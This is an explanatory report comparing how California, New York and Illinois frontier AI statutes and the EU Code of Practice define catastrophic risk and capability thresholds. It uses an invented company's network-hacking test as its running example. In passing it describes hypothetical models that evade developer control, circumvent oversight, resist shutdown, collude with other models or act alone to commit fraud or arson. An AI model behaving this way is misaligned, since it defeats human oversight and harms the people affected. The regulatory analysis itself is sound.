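# Risk domains that frontier AI laws and the EU Code of Practice require developers' thresholds to cover

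## Safety frameworks, capability thresholds and the laws that now require them

A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer sets out how it tests its most capable models for severe dangers, on the scale of a biological weapon or a crippling attack on computer networks, and what it will do about any it finds. Developers first wrote these documents voluntarily. California has required them by law since January 2026, New York will do so from 1 January 2027 and Illinois from 1 January 2028. In the European Union, following a code of practice is a recognised way for developers to meet comparable duties under the EU's AI Act. The American statutes use the term "frontier AI framework" ("frontier" meaning the most advanced models of the day) and the European code uses "Safety and Security Framework", but the documents serve much the same purpose.

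### How a threshold works

A framework works by setting capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability at which the developer says it will need stronger safeguards or have to make a decision.

Suppose a company has trained a new model and worries that it could break into computer networks. The company builds forty practice networks, each with a hidden weakness, and lets the model attack them without human help. Its framework sets the threshold at twenty successful break-ins. Below that number, the company releases a model under its ordinary safeguards. The previous model broke into six networks, but the new one breaks into twenty-three, so the company must apply the safeguards its framework sets for that level. It offers the model's hacking abilities only to customers whose identity it has checked, and it moves the model's weights (the numbers that training produces, which anyone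 would need to run a copy) to a more secure store.

A threshold measures what a model can do, so that the developer can act before any harm occurs. The developer in this example chose the number twenty, and another could choose ten, thirty or a different test altogether. A framework may also set several levels for one danger, with stronger safeguards at each higher level.

### From company policy to legal duty

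The California legislature opened Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces in full, with findings that describe the voluntary origins of frameworks. It found that the major developers had already made it an "industry best practice" to write, use and publish frameworks, but that not all of these developers reported in a way that was "consistent and sufficient". New York's legislators later used nearly the same words.

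A company can change or abandon a voluntary framework whenever it wants, leave out an awkward risk or never publish the framework. SB 53 requires developers covered by its framework duty to write, publish, implement and comply with a framework, and the state can seek a penalty if a developer violates its own. The developer still writes the text and may loosen it later, as long as it publishes any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

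### The four instruments

| Instrument | Who needs a framework | Legal force | Framework duty begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Large frontier developers | Statute, in force | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Statute, enacted but not yet in effect | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Statute, enacted but not yet in effect | 1 January 2028 |
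| EU Code of Practice, Safety and Security chapter | Signatories whose models carry "systemic risk" | Voluntary route to compliance with Article 55 of the AI Act, which is binding | The Act's duties apply from 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 |

The three states use the same test for coverage. A frontier model is a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including any later fine-tuning by the developer. A large frontier developer is a company that trains such a model and, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The 10^26 figure is often called a threshold too, but it only determines which companies the law covers, not whether a particular model is dangerous.

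Because of the revenue test, a start-up that develops a very large model but has little revenue does not need a framework, though it must still publish a basic transparency report and report serious incidents. California's legislators acknowledged in their findings that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that more legislation may then be necessary. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". It is not required to review the definition of "catastrophic risk", which determines the dangers a framework must address.

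California's SB 53 became law on 29 September 2025 and has been in force since January 2026, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten matters, including thresholds, the safeguards tied to them, the use of outside assessors, the protection of unreleased model weights, and risks from the developer's internal use of its own models. Only the state's Attorney General can sue, for up to $1 million per violation.

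New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act dates from 2025, but an amendment of March 2026 replaced its text with one very close to California's. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) contains the same ten matters in the same order. The wording differs slightly, in that a New York framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" them, while California's law uses only "describes" and "approaches". Whether that produces fuller documents will depend on enforcement, which has not started. The act applies to models developed, deployed or operated wholly or partly in New York, wherever the company has its headquarters. Penalties rise to $3 million for repeat violations.

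New York has also done more than California to set up administration and enforcement. A dedicated office in the state's Department of Financial Services will administer the act and can issue rules under it. Large frontier developers must register by 1 January 2027 through a portal that is already open, and the Attorney General announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*.

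Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. When the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, large developers must have a disclosure statement on file with the state, and whistleblower protections begin. The duty to have a framework starts a year later, on 1 January 2028, according to the enrolled text in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. A developer covered by all three statutes will therefore need a framework for California and New York throughout 2027, but not for Illinois until 2028.

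From 2028, Illinois requires large frontier developers to hire an independent third-party auditor every year to check whether they have complied with the framework and transparency duties. They must also publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report. Neither California nor New York requires this. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) nonetheless describes the three statutes as "substantially harmonized" and as a national standard in practice, since developers will offer their models in all three states. That description is fair for the definition of catastrophic risk, but the reporting deadlines and audit requirements differ.

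Congress could still override all three laws. It has not done so, and the past year's attempts came from the executive branch, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) recounts. A pending House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from placing new obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting, which make up most of these statutes. One of its two sponsors, Lori Trahan, proposed in November 2026 that state laws more protective than the bill should survive. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it.

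The first of the EU's two layers is Article 55 of the AI Act, which is binding law. It requires providers of general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale risks specific to the most capable models, to evaluate their models, including by deliberately trying to make them misbehave. Providers must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against cyberattack. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, with a transitional period for models already on the market, and the European Commission has had the power to enforce them, including through fines, since 2 August 2026. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), an Arabic-language news report from October 2026, gives both dates and adds that the Commission was then reviewing answers from more than 30 companies to questions about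 their safety and security measures. Such a request for information does not mean the Commission has found that a company broke the law.

The Code of Practice is voluntary, but Article 55 applies whether or not a provider signs it. Independent experts drafted the Code, the European Commission published it on 10 July 2025, and the Commission and the AI Board have since confirmed it as an adequate way to show compliance. Signing and following it gives a provider a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, providers that do not sign must demonstrate compliance by other means.

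Only one of the Code's three chapters, Safety and Security, concerns severe risks. In it, signatories commit to a framework that describes their tests, their "systemic risk tiers" (the Code's counterpart of capability thresholds) and, in outline, the safeguards they would need at each tier. They also estimate when a model will exceed the highest tier that any of their models has reached. The American statutes do not require this estimate. Before putting a model on the market, a signatory must identify and analyse the model's systemic risks and decide whether they are acceptable. If they are not, the signatory adds safeguards and assesses the model again.

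European rules formally cover more developers than American ones. The AI Act presumes systemic risk once training takes more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure, and small companies get simpler ways to comply rather than an exemption. In a statement that opens the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who chaired the drafting said they had written the chapter for only about 5 to 15 providers. They warned that hundreds of models could pass the 10^25 threshold within a few years and urged the Commission to update it.

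### Who has signed the Code

Euronews (2025) reported that about 26 companies were among the first signatories in August 2025. On 9 September 2026, the list in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) had 21 names, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The Commission separately lists xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, as a signatory of only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta is not listed. It announced in 2025 that it would not sign, arguing that the Code restricts innovation, and must therefore show the Commission another way that it meets the AI Act's requirements.

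The Commission does not list the 21 names by chapter. The Safety and Security chapter is optional for providers that neither have nor plan a model with systemic risk, so a company can be on the list without having taken on the safety commitments. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are more likely to have taken them on, because the drafting chairs named a model from each as an example of what the chapter covers.

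### Which risks, how high, and what then

A law that requires safety thresholds could fix which risks a developer must look for, how high the developer sets the threshold for each, or what the developer must do once a model crosses it. If the invented company drops hacking from its framework, it never runs the hacking test. If it keeps hacking but raises the threshold from twenty break-ins to thirty-five, it releases the same model under ordinary safeguards. If it keeps the threshold at twenty but promises only a meeting of senior managers when a model reaches it, crossing the threshold may change nothing for the public.

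The American statutes do not specify how many break-ins, or how much of any other danger, would cross a threshold. They refer to thresholds "used by the large frontier developer", so the developer decides where to set them. The developer also chooses its safeguards, but it must describe how it applies them and then follow that description. The Code requires more once a model crosses a threshold, because the signatory must tie safeguards to each tier and may not simply release a model whose risks it has judged unacceptable. But the signatory also sets the tiers and writes the criteria for "acceptable".

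The drafters left developers less choice about which risks a framework must cover. California, New York and Illinois use one shared definition of catastrophic risk to set the required risks, while the Code lists four that every signatory of its safety chapter must assess. How much discretion developers keep depends on exactly what the definition and the list include.

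## The definition of catastrophic risk in California, New York and Illinois

California, New York and Illinois define catastrophic risk in the same words, apart from numbering and punctuation. A company that works out what the definition covers in California can use the same analysis in the other two states, unless a court or agency in one state interprets the words differently.

In plain terms, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's handling of a frontier model will materially contribute to very serious harm. The harm must exceed a minimum, or harm floor: more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. It must also arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of three things, which lawyers would call the prongs of the definition:

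- it gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- it carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision;
- it evades the control of its developer or user.

A risk must meet both the harm floor and a prong. If hospitals rely on a model to calculate drug doses and an error in the model kills 60 patients, the deaths exceed the floor, but the model did not build a weapon, commit any of the listed crimes or escape anyone's control. A developer could leave that danger out of its framework and still comply. If a model escapes its developer's control but could not plausibly do much damage, the risk meets a prong but not the floor.

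### The general conditions

None of the statutes defines "foreseeable" or "material", or attaches a probability to either term. A developer might estimate a one in 100,000 chance each year that its model will help someone cause an engineered outbreak that kills two million people, which is an expected toll of 20 deaths a year. Companies could disagree about whether that risk is material, because the harm is so large and the chance so small, and the statutes leave the initial judgment to each company.

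The risk must come from the developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of the model, which covers much more than public release. Storage matters because a thief could copy the weights from a poorly protected server. Use includes the developer's employees running the model before customers have access to it.

The developer's activity must "materially contribute" to the harm, so it doesn't have to be the only or main cause. If a terrorist group builds a weapon with a model's help, the group is responsible for the attack, but the model's help can still be a material contribution. The statutes set no minimum size for the contribution.

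The harm floor counts deaths and serious injuries together, so on a natural reading 30 deaths and 25 serious injuries are enough. "Serious injury" is undefined. "Property" means "tangible or intangible property", which probably includes bank balances and valuable data as well as buildings. If an attack shuts down a payment network for two days and shops lose $3 billion in sales, it is less clear whether that lost income counts as "damage to, or loss of, property".

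A fall in a company's share price does not count towards the damage floor. If a cyberattack does $200 million of damage to a bank's systems and lowers its market value by $5 billion, only the $200 million counts. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law, in relation to transparency* (2026) states this rule in its own section, and an earlier printing of the Illinois bill, published by the Illinois General Assembly, has the same rule. California added it late in drafting, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 11 September 2025.

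The requirement of a "single incident" is probably the most restrictive of the general conditions. Suppose a model, acting alone, tricks 200,000 people into sending it $6,000 each, for a total of $1.2 billion. If the thefts all happen in one night through one flaw in a banking app, they look like a single incident. If the model approaches its victims one by one over eight months, a developer could argue that there were 200,000 incidents, each far below the floor. The laws do not define "incident", though an earlier California draft contained wording that would have settled the point.

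### The three prongs and the part people play

The prongs differ in how much human involvement they allow. The weapons prong can apply even when a person is in charge throughout, as long as the model helps. The prong on cyberattack and other crimes applies only when the model acts with no meaningful human involvement, so it does not cover a criminal who directs a model through each step of a break-in. The control prong applies when a model escapes the control of the people who are supposed to direct it, regardless of what it does afterward.

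A single event can satisfy more than one prong. A model that escapes its developer's control and then attacks a power grid by itself is both evading control and carrying out a cyberattack. Some very harmful uses satisfy no prong. If a model helps a person make a conventional bomb, the risk is outside the definition even if the bomb kills hundreds, because the bomb is not a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon and the person remains in charge.

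### What the states exclude

Three exclusions follow the prongs. The most important covers information that a model outputs if it is already publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model, such as a chemistry textbook.

This exclusion reflects the idea of marginal risk, meaning the danger a model adds to what existed without it. The working group that California's governor convened on frontier AI had recommended that legislators focus on it. In explaining the bill, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection contrasted a search engine, which might lead someone to information about the deadliest pathogens, with a frontier model, which could combine that information and guide the person through making a new pathogen.

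The example helps with a hard case. Suppose the steps for making a toxin are scattered across forty published papers, and a model assembles them into one clear protocol and corrects the mistakes. Every fact is public but the protocol is not, and on the committee's reasoning the law is meant to cover the danger added by assembling it. A developer could still argue that the protocol is substantially similar in form to the forty papers, and the statute's wording does not rule that out.

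The exclusion covers only information, so it does not apply when a model breaks into a network, even by publicly known methods. The other source also cannot be a foundation model, so a developer cannot rely on the exclusion by showing that the dangerous answer was available from a competitor's chatbot.

The exclusion for "lawful activity of the federal government" would cover, for example, a lawful military operation that uses a frontier model. It does not cover the activity of state or foreign governments, or unlawful federal activity.

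The last exclusion covers harm that a model causes in combination with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. It adds little, because the definition already requires a material contribution. Its main use may be to reassure developers whose models run inside larger products that they are not responsible for every fault in those products.

### How California folded "dangerous capabilities" into the definition

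Two months before SB 53 passed, its risk list was longer and worked differently. The earlier of the Assembly committee's two analyses, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) for the hearing of 16 July, describes a bill with two linked definitions. A "dangerous capability" was the capacity of a model to do any of four things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
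- conduct a cyberattack or assist in one;
- commit extortion, theft or a serious or violent felony with limited human intervention;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

Catastrophic risk then meant a foreseeable and material risk of more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, involving one of those capabilities. The harm could arise from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". The eight-month fraud described above would fairly clearly have counted under that wording.

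By September the legislature had removed the separate definition and moved a revised list into the definition of catastrophic risk. The revised list combined cyberattack and other crimes into one prong. It dropped the word "assist" from the part on cyberattack and replaced "limited human intervention" with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". It also narrowed the category of serious or violent felonies to murder and assault, and dropped "scheme, or course of conduct". The legislature added the exclusions in the same round of changes.

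The committee's September analysis listed these changes among several that had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, two industry groups, opposed the bill outright. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations opposed it unless the legislature amended it. The analysis does not record which group asked for which change. Another change broadened the bill by lowering the harm floor from more than 100 casualties to more than 50.

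The merger also changed the list from describing dangerous capabilities a model could have to describing what a model does during an incident. A developer could test for a dangerous capability directly, as the invented company does when it tests for hacking on its forty practice networks. Under the enacted prongs, a developer has to work backwards from a disaster to the abilities that would make it possible, and then decide which of them to test.

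### How the definition reaches a developer's thresholds

Most of the developer's duties under the statutes depend on the definition of catastrophic risk. The statutes define a frontier AI framework as a set of protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". Large frontier developers must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk in the transparency report for each new model. They must also send to the state summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months unless another schedule applies. Developers do not have to cover dangers outside the definition in any of these documents.

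Incident reporting is a partial exception. Developers must report a loss of control that causes even one death or injury, which is far below the harm floor. The state may therefore learn about a type of accident that no framework had to cover.

The same sentence links thresholds to catastrophic risk in all three laws (section 22757.12(a)(2) of California's code, section 1421(1)(b) of New York's and section 10(a)(2) of the Illinois act). A framework must describe how the developer defines and assesses the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model has "capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk". These "may include multiple-tiered thresholds", so developers can set several levels for one danger but don't have to.

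### Whether each prong needs its own threshold

The invented company's framework sets a threshold of twenty break-ins into practice networks. If it sets none for weapons or for evading control, the company has still described a threshold for a capability that could pose a catastrophic risk. The statutes do not expressly state whether it must also have one for each of the other two prongs.

The argument that a framework's thresholds must cover every domain in the definition starts from their purpose, which is to identify whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. Expert-level help with a biological weapon is such a capability, and tests of a model's hacking ability will not detect it. The statutes also require a framework to deal with catastrophic risks, in the plural. There is a further argument for covering evasion of control. Another of the ten matters a framework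 must address is risk from internal use, expressly including a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms", so a framework that ignored control altogether would omit something the statutes name.

The opposing argument relies on the phrase "thresholds used by the large frontier developer". In California and Illinois, the developer must describe how it "approaches" defining and assessing these thresholds. Read literally, this requires developers to describe whatever thresholds they have, but not to create any particular one. The September analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection supports this reading. It states that the bill prescribes no particular standards for the disclosures and only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they assess, mitigate and manage catastrophic risks, and "whether" allows for the possibility that a developer does not.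 The analysis is evidence of what legislators understood, but a court need not follow it.

The bill's history supports the same conclusion. In July, SB 53's author agreed to an amendment requiring developers to report thresholds for "both catastrophic risks and dangerous capabilities", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Listing four dangerous capabilities separately would have made it much harder to argue that a threshold for one of them was enough. The legislature made that easier to argue when it removed the separate definition. The same package of amendments would have required a developer to tell the Attorney General when a model first crossed certain thresholds, but the enacted law contains no such duty.

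The most defensible reading lies between the two. A developer has to address every prong under which its models pose a foreseeable and material risk, because a framework that skipped one would not be a set of protocols for managing catastrophic risks. But the developer can choose how to address each prong. It might use one threshold, for a model's ability to act alone over long periods, to cover both autonomous crime and evading control. It might also explain that it has not yet set a threshold for weapons because its models are still far from being useful to weapon-makers.

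On this reading, the hypothetical company's framework is deficient if it doesn't address weapons and control, but may be adequate if it discusses them and explains why it has no threshold for them. That explanation would have to be honest, because all three states prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. In California only the Attorney General can sue, so the Attorney General's interpretation will matter before any court's.

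New York's version is somewhat stricter because of the words "in detail" and "handles". A developer with no threshold would find it harder to describe in detail how it handles one. The July draft of SB 53 had already required developers to describe their protocols "in specific detail", but California dropped the phrase before enactment. Illinois legislated last and followed California's final wording.

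### New York's "critical harm" and its replacement

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), bill S6953-B, used the term "critical harm" and listed two ways it could occur, through a weapon or through a crime that a model commits by itself. The bill that replaced this text, printed on 8 January 2026, uses California's definition of catastrophic risk instead.

| | "Critical harm" (2025 bill) | "Catastrophic risk" (replacement) |
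|---|---|---|
| Deaths or serious injuries | 100 or more | More than 50 |
| Financial harm | At least $1 billion in damages to rights in money or property | More than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property, leaving out lost share value |
| Single incident | No such requirement | Required |
| Weapons | Creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon | Expert-level help in creating or releasing one |
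| Crimes by a model acting alone | Any penal-law crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence, or soliciting or aiding one | Cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft |
| Evading control | A matter to test for | A separate prong |
| Publicly accessible information | No exclusion | Excluded |

New York's replacement text covers more than the 2025 bill in some respects. The casualty figure is about half what it was. Evading control, which the 2025 bill only required developers' testing procedures to consider, is now a route to catastrophic risk in its own right. The new text also introduced the duty to describe capability thresholds, which the 2025 bill did not mention.

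New York also replaced a difficult causation test with "materially contribute", which is easier to satisfy. Under the 2025 bill, harm that a human inflicted counted against the developer only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in it, the human's conduct was a foreseeable and probable consequence of those activities, and the developer could reasonably have prevented or mitigated the harm. A developer could have used any of these conditions to argue that a terrorist's misuse of its model was outside the law.

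The new law covers less than the 2025 bill, mostly because of its list of crimes. For example, a model running a factory might act alone, through controls its operator gave it, and deliberately start a fire that destroys $2 billion of equipment but injures nobody. That would be arson if a human did it, and the 2025 bill would have covered it. Arson is not on the new list, so the developer would have to consider whether the fire was a cyberattack or an evasion of control, and neither clearly fits. The single-incident requirement and the exclusion for public information narrow the law further. The new law also drops the 2025 bill's requirement that developers test whether someone could use a model to create another frontier model in a way that raised the risk of critical harm.

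The largest loss was in the definition's legal effect. The 2025 bill required developers to put in place appropriate safeguards against an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and barred them from deploying a model that would create one. The replacement has the framework duty instead and does not ban deployment. A broader definition attached to a ban would have constrained companies far more than the present one does.

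Some summaries still describe the superseded version of New York's law. AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) covers the version enacted on 19 December 2025 and mentions a prohibition on deployments that pose "critical harm risks". Any comparison that gives New York a figure of 100 casualties or a ban on deployment also describes the superseded version.

### How the states could change the list

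The annual review by California's Department of Technology does not cover the definition of catastrophic risk. The July draft would have let the Attorney General redefine "large developer" by regulation, but not change the list of risks. The legislature then replaced that power with the department's annual recommendations. The enacted text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) lets the state's Office of Emergency Services make regulations only to recognise federal incident-reporting rules as an acceptable substitute for the state's own. The legislature would have to pass another bill to add a fourth prong to the definition or restore the word "assist".

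New York and Illinois require a wider review. From 1 January 2028, the New York office that administers the act must publish an annual report that includes any "recommended updates to this article", which could include a change to the definition of catastrophic risk. The report goes to the governor and legislative leaders, who don't have to act on it. The Illinois Emergency Management Agency must produce a similar report in consultation with the Attorney General, with the first due by 1 January 2029, according to the Illinois General Assembly.

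New York's office can also make rules under section 1429 of the act, which has two parts. The first lets the office adopt rules "to implement the provisions of this article as needed". That would naturally support a rule explaining what "single incident" means or requiring frameworks to address each prong in turn, but it would be a weak basis for adding a domain. The legislature wrote a closed list of three prongs, so a rule adding harmful manipulation as a fourth would change the definition rather than implement it. A developer would have a strong case against such a rule in court.

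The second part goes further, saying that the office "may consider additional reporting or publication requirements" for information, consistent with the act's purpose, if it finds that doing so would help safety and transparency. The examples include sharing plans and the transmission of frameworks to the office. The office might use this power to make developers publish what they know about a danger outside the three prongs, such as manipulation. Such a rule would not make manipulation a catastrophic risk, so developers would not have to describe thresholds or safeguards for it, but they could face penalties for failing to publish the required information. A court might not allow even this rule, because the examples all concern how information about matters already in the act reaches the office or the public, and the court might limit the power to similar cases.

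The earlier printing of Illinois's SB 315 gave the state's agency no comparable general power to make rules. If New York used section 1429 to require more disclosures, developers would have to make them only there, and the three laws' requirements would begin to diverge even though their definitions stayed identical.

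## The four risks specified in the EU Code of Practice

The American statutes leave it unclear whether a framework needs a threshold for each prong of catastrophic risk. The Code of Practice settles the equivalent question for companies that have signed its Safety and Security chapter. It lists four "specified systemic risks", and a signatory must define at least one systemic risk tier for each:

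- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents;
- loss of human control over a model;
- cyber offence, meaning large-scale and sophisticated cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

The list has no equivalent of the American harm floor, so a signatory's duty to assess these risks does not depend on a minimum number of deaths or amount of financial damage.

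### How a signatory identifies risks

The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) gives signatories two ways of identifying risks under Measure 2.1. One is a fixed list of four risks in Appendix 1.4, which signatories must include whatever else they find. The other is an open search for any other large-scale danger that the model could create.

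A signatory whose model is poor at biology must therefore still treat biological weapons as an identified risk and analyse it. The analysis can be short, though. The chapter's recitals (its introductory paragraphs) call for scrutiny in proportion to the risk, and they allow a "less advanced process" where that is enough to rule a risk out conclusively. If a model does no better than guesswork on basic questions about viruses, a simple test may be enough.

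### From scenario to estimate

Suppose the invented company with the forty practice networks has signed the Code and wants to sell its new model in Europe. The model has broken into twenty-three of those networks. Cyber offence is on the fixed list, so the company has to complete the whole procedure for that risk before the model goes on the market.

The company starts by writing scenarios, which are accounts of how the risk could turn into real harm (Measure 2.2). The Code requires an "appropriate" number of them in appropriate detail and leaves the signatory to judge what is appropriate. The company writes two. In one, a gang with little technical skill uses the model to shut down a hospital network and demand a ransom. In the other, a gang that already knows how to do this uses the model to attack fifty hospitals at once.

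The company then analyses the risk (Measures 3.1 to 3.5). It gathers information that doesn't depend on its own model, such as records of past ransom attacks and the abilities of rival models. It also tests the model on the practice networks. The company must get at least as much out of the model as the attackers in its scenarios could, so it gives the model the tools and computing time a skilled gang would have. Qualified outside evaluators must test the model too, unless the company searched early and found none. The Code treats at least 20 business days as an appropriate period for most evaluations.

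Next the company models the path from a break-in to a closed hospital, and estimates how probable and how severe the harm would be. The estimate may be in words, such as "unlikely" and "high", so two signatories could write the same estimate with quite different probabilities in mind. After release, the company keeps gathering information about how people use the model and what it can do.

### What a tier must look like

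Measure 4.1 requires the company to define "appropriate" tiers for cyber offence. The tiers must be measurable and based on the model's capabilities, and at least one must be a tier that the model has not reached.

A signatory may add other elements to a tier, such as the model's propensities (its tendencies to behave in certain ways) or an estimate of risk, but it can't leave capabilities out. This matters most for loss of control, where a developer might consider a model's willingness to resist shutdown a better indicator of risk than its ability to do so. The developer can include willingness in the tier, but must also include a measure of ability.

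A tier defined as "breaks into twenty of forty practice networks" is clearly measurable, but "poses a severe cyber threat" is not, because two people could disagree about whether the same test results meet it. "Gives a beginner meaningful help in attacking a hospital" is harder to classify. The Code doesn't explicitly require a tier to include a number. The company could make this tier measurable by comparing beginners with and without the model and stating in advance how large a difference counts as meaningful. If it did neither, the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, could reasonably object.

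The rule requiring an unreached tier prevents a signatory from running out of thresholds as its models improve. A company whose only tier was twenty break-ins would have to add a higher one once its model passed twenty. It could add tiers at thirty and thirty-eight, but the Code does not state how far apart tiers should be, so it could instead put its next tier at forty out of forty, when the warning would be of little use.

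The main check on such a choice is that the signatory must explain how its use of the tiers ensures that each risk is acceptable. It must also give the AI Office an unredacted copy of the framework within five business days of confirming it. The Code does not require the AI Office to approve the framework first.

Risk tiers can follow the right format and still be set at the wrong levels. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published an example framework based mainly on the chapter, including a section on risk tiers, but warned that it did not believe the document "reduces risks to acceptable levels".

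For risks other than the four specified ones, a signatory may use other criteria if capability tiers are unsuitable. For example, if thousands of investment firms ran their trading on one model, it might lead them all to sell at the same moment. That danger would depend more on how many firms used the model than on its capabilities, so a limit on its share of trading might work better than a capability tier. The Code doesn't allow this alternative for the four specified risks, so a signatory must define a measurable tier for harmful manipulation even if it thinks nobody can yet measure persuasion well.

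### The safety margin and the decision

The company also needs acceptance criteria, which are rules for deciding whether a risk is tolerable given the tier a model has reached. It will sell a model at the second tier (thirty break-ins) only if expert testers get past the safeguards in at most two of fifty attempts.

The company must apply these criteria with a safety margin that allows for later improvements in the model, tests that understated its abilities, and safeguards that fail. The Code does not fix the margin's size. In the company's own tests, its previous model achieved six break-ins, but outside researchers with better tools later got it to achieve eight, a third more. Adding a third to the new model's score of twenty-three gives about thirty-one, so the company treats the new model as having reached the second tier, although its measured score is only in the first. A company with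 a smaller margin could release the same model under lighter safeguards.

In the first round, the expert testers get past the safeguards nine times out of fifty, so the risk is unacceptable and Measure 4.2 bars the company from proceeding. The company holds the model back, adds a second filter and limits the hacking features to security firms it has vetted. It then repeats the identification, analysis and decision steps. This time the testers succeed once, and the company judges the risk acceptable.

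The developer also has to judge the model's overall systemic risk. Each of the four risks could be barely tolerable on its own while their combined risk is too high, but the Code doesn't prescribe a method for combining them.

Measure 4.2 covers continued development and use as well as sale, so a signatory that finds an unacceptable risk halfway through training is not allowed to continue unchanged. But the full procedure is required only before release and on certain later occasions. During training, the signatory runs lighter tests at points it chooses.

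The company reports all this to the AI Office in a Model Report, due by the time the model goes on the market. The report must contain a detailed justification of the decision, the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. A signatory that the AI Office considers to be acting in good faith may send an interim version and deliver the full report up to 15 business days later, so the AI Office may see most of the evidence only after customers have the model.

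A signatory may have to repeat the full procedure after a serious incident or a near miss. Even without one, it must usually update the report for its most capable models at least every six months. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), by late November 2026 the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had recently had and how they had changed their risk assessments in response.

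### Risks and their sources

The Code distinguishes a systemic risk from a "source" of systemic risk, which is a factor that might give rise to a risk, alone or combined with others. Appendix 1.3 gives a non-exhaustive list of 37 potential sources. Fourteen are capabilities, such as operating autonomously or evading human oversight. Ten are propensities, such as a tendency to collude with other models. The remaining thirteen concern the model's circumstances, including its access to tools and how easily someone could steal a copy of it.

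A signatory has to consider sources of systemic risk when it identifies risks, but it doesn't have to define a tier for each source. The Code lists the ability to automate AI research and development as a source, not as a specified risk. A signatory could therefore comply without a separate tier for that ability, provided it deals properly with any systemic risk the ability contributes to.

In practice, though, signatories define tiers by measuring sources of risk. The company's count of break-ins measures offensive cyber capability, a source, and the company uses it as a tier for cyber offence, a risk. When a risk has many sources, the signatory chooses which ones to measure. One developer might base its loss-of-control tier on whether a model can copy itself to other computers, and another on whether it can do the work of an AI researcher. The same model could then reach one developer's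 tier and fall well short of the other's, even though both tiers are for the same specified risk.

### Relief for "similarly safe or safer" models

Developers often release smaller or cheaper versions of models they have already assessed. Appendix 2 reduces the work when a new model is no more dangerous than a "safe reference model". The reference model must either have been on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025 or have been through the full procedure with an acceptable result. The signatory must also know the reference model well enough to compare the two, and must have no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

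The new model must then meet three conditions: the signatory foresees no materially different scenario for it, it scores no higher than the reference model on relevant, up-to-date benchmarks, and no known difference between the two models would materially increase the risk.

The comparison applies to one risk at a time. If the invented company makes a smaller version of its model that breaks into only fifteen networks, the smaller version may qualify for cyber offence. If the company has also trained this version on chemistry papers and it does better at chemistry, it fails the comparison for chemical weapons.

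A qualifying model does not need outside evaluators for the risk in question, before or after release. If it qualifies for every identified risk, the signatory can also skip the six-monthly report updates. The signatory must still include all four specified risks, write scenarios and run its own evaluations. If the reference model later turns out not to be safe, the signatory has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped.

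The relief could allow danger to build up gradually. Signatories may disregard minor increases in capability that don't materially raise the risk, and a new model can become a reference once it has gone through the full procedure. If successive models broke into twenty-three, twenty-four and then twenty-five networks, each might pass as similar to the one before. Signatories have to include a "sufficiently wide safety margin" in the comparison, which should catch some of this drift, but Appendix 2 sets no limit on the total increase across a series.

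### What binds a provider that has not signed

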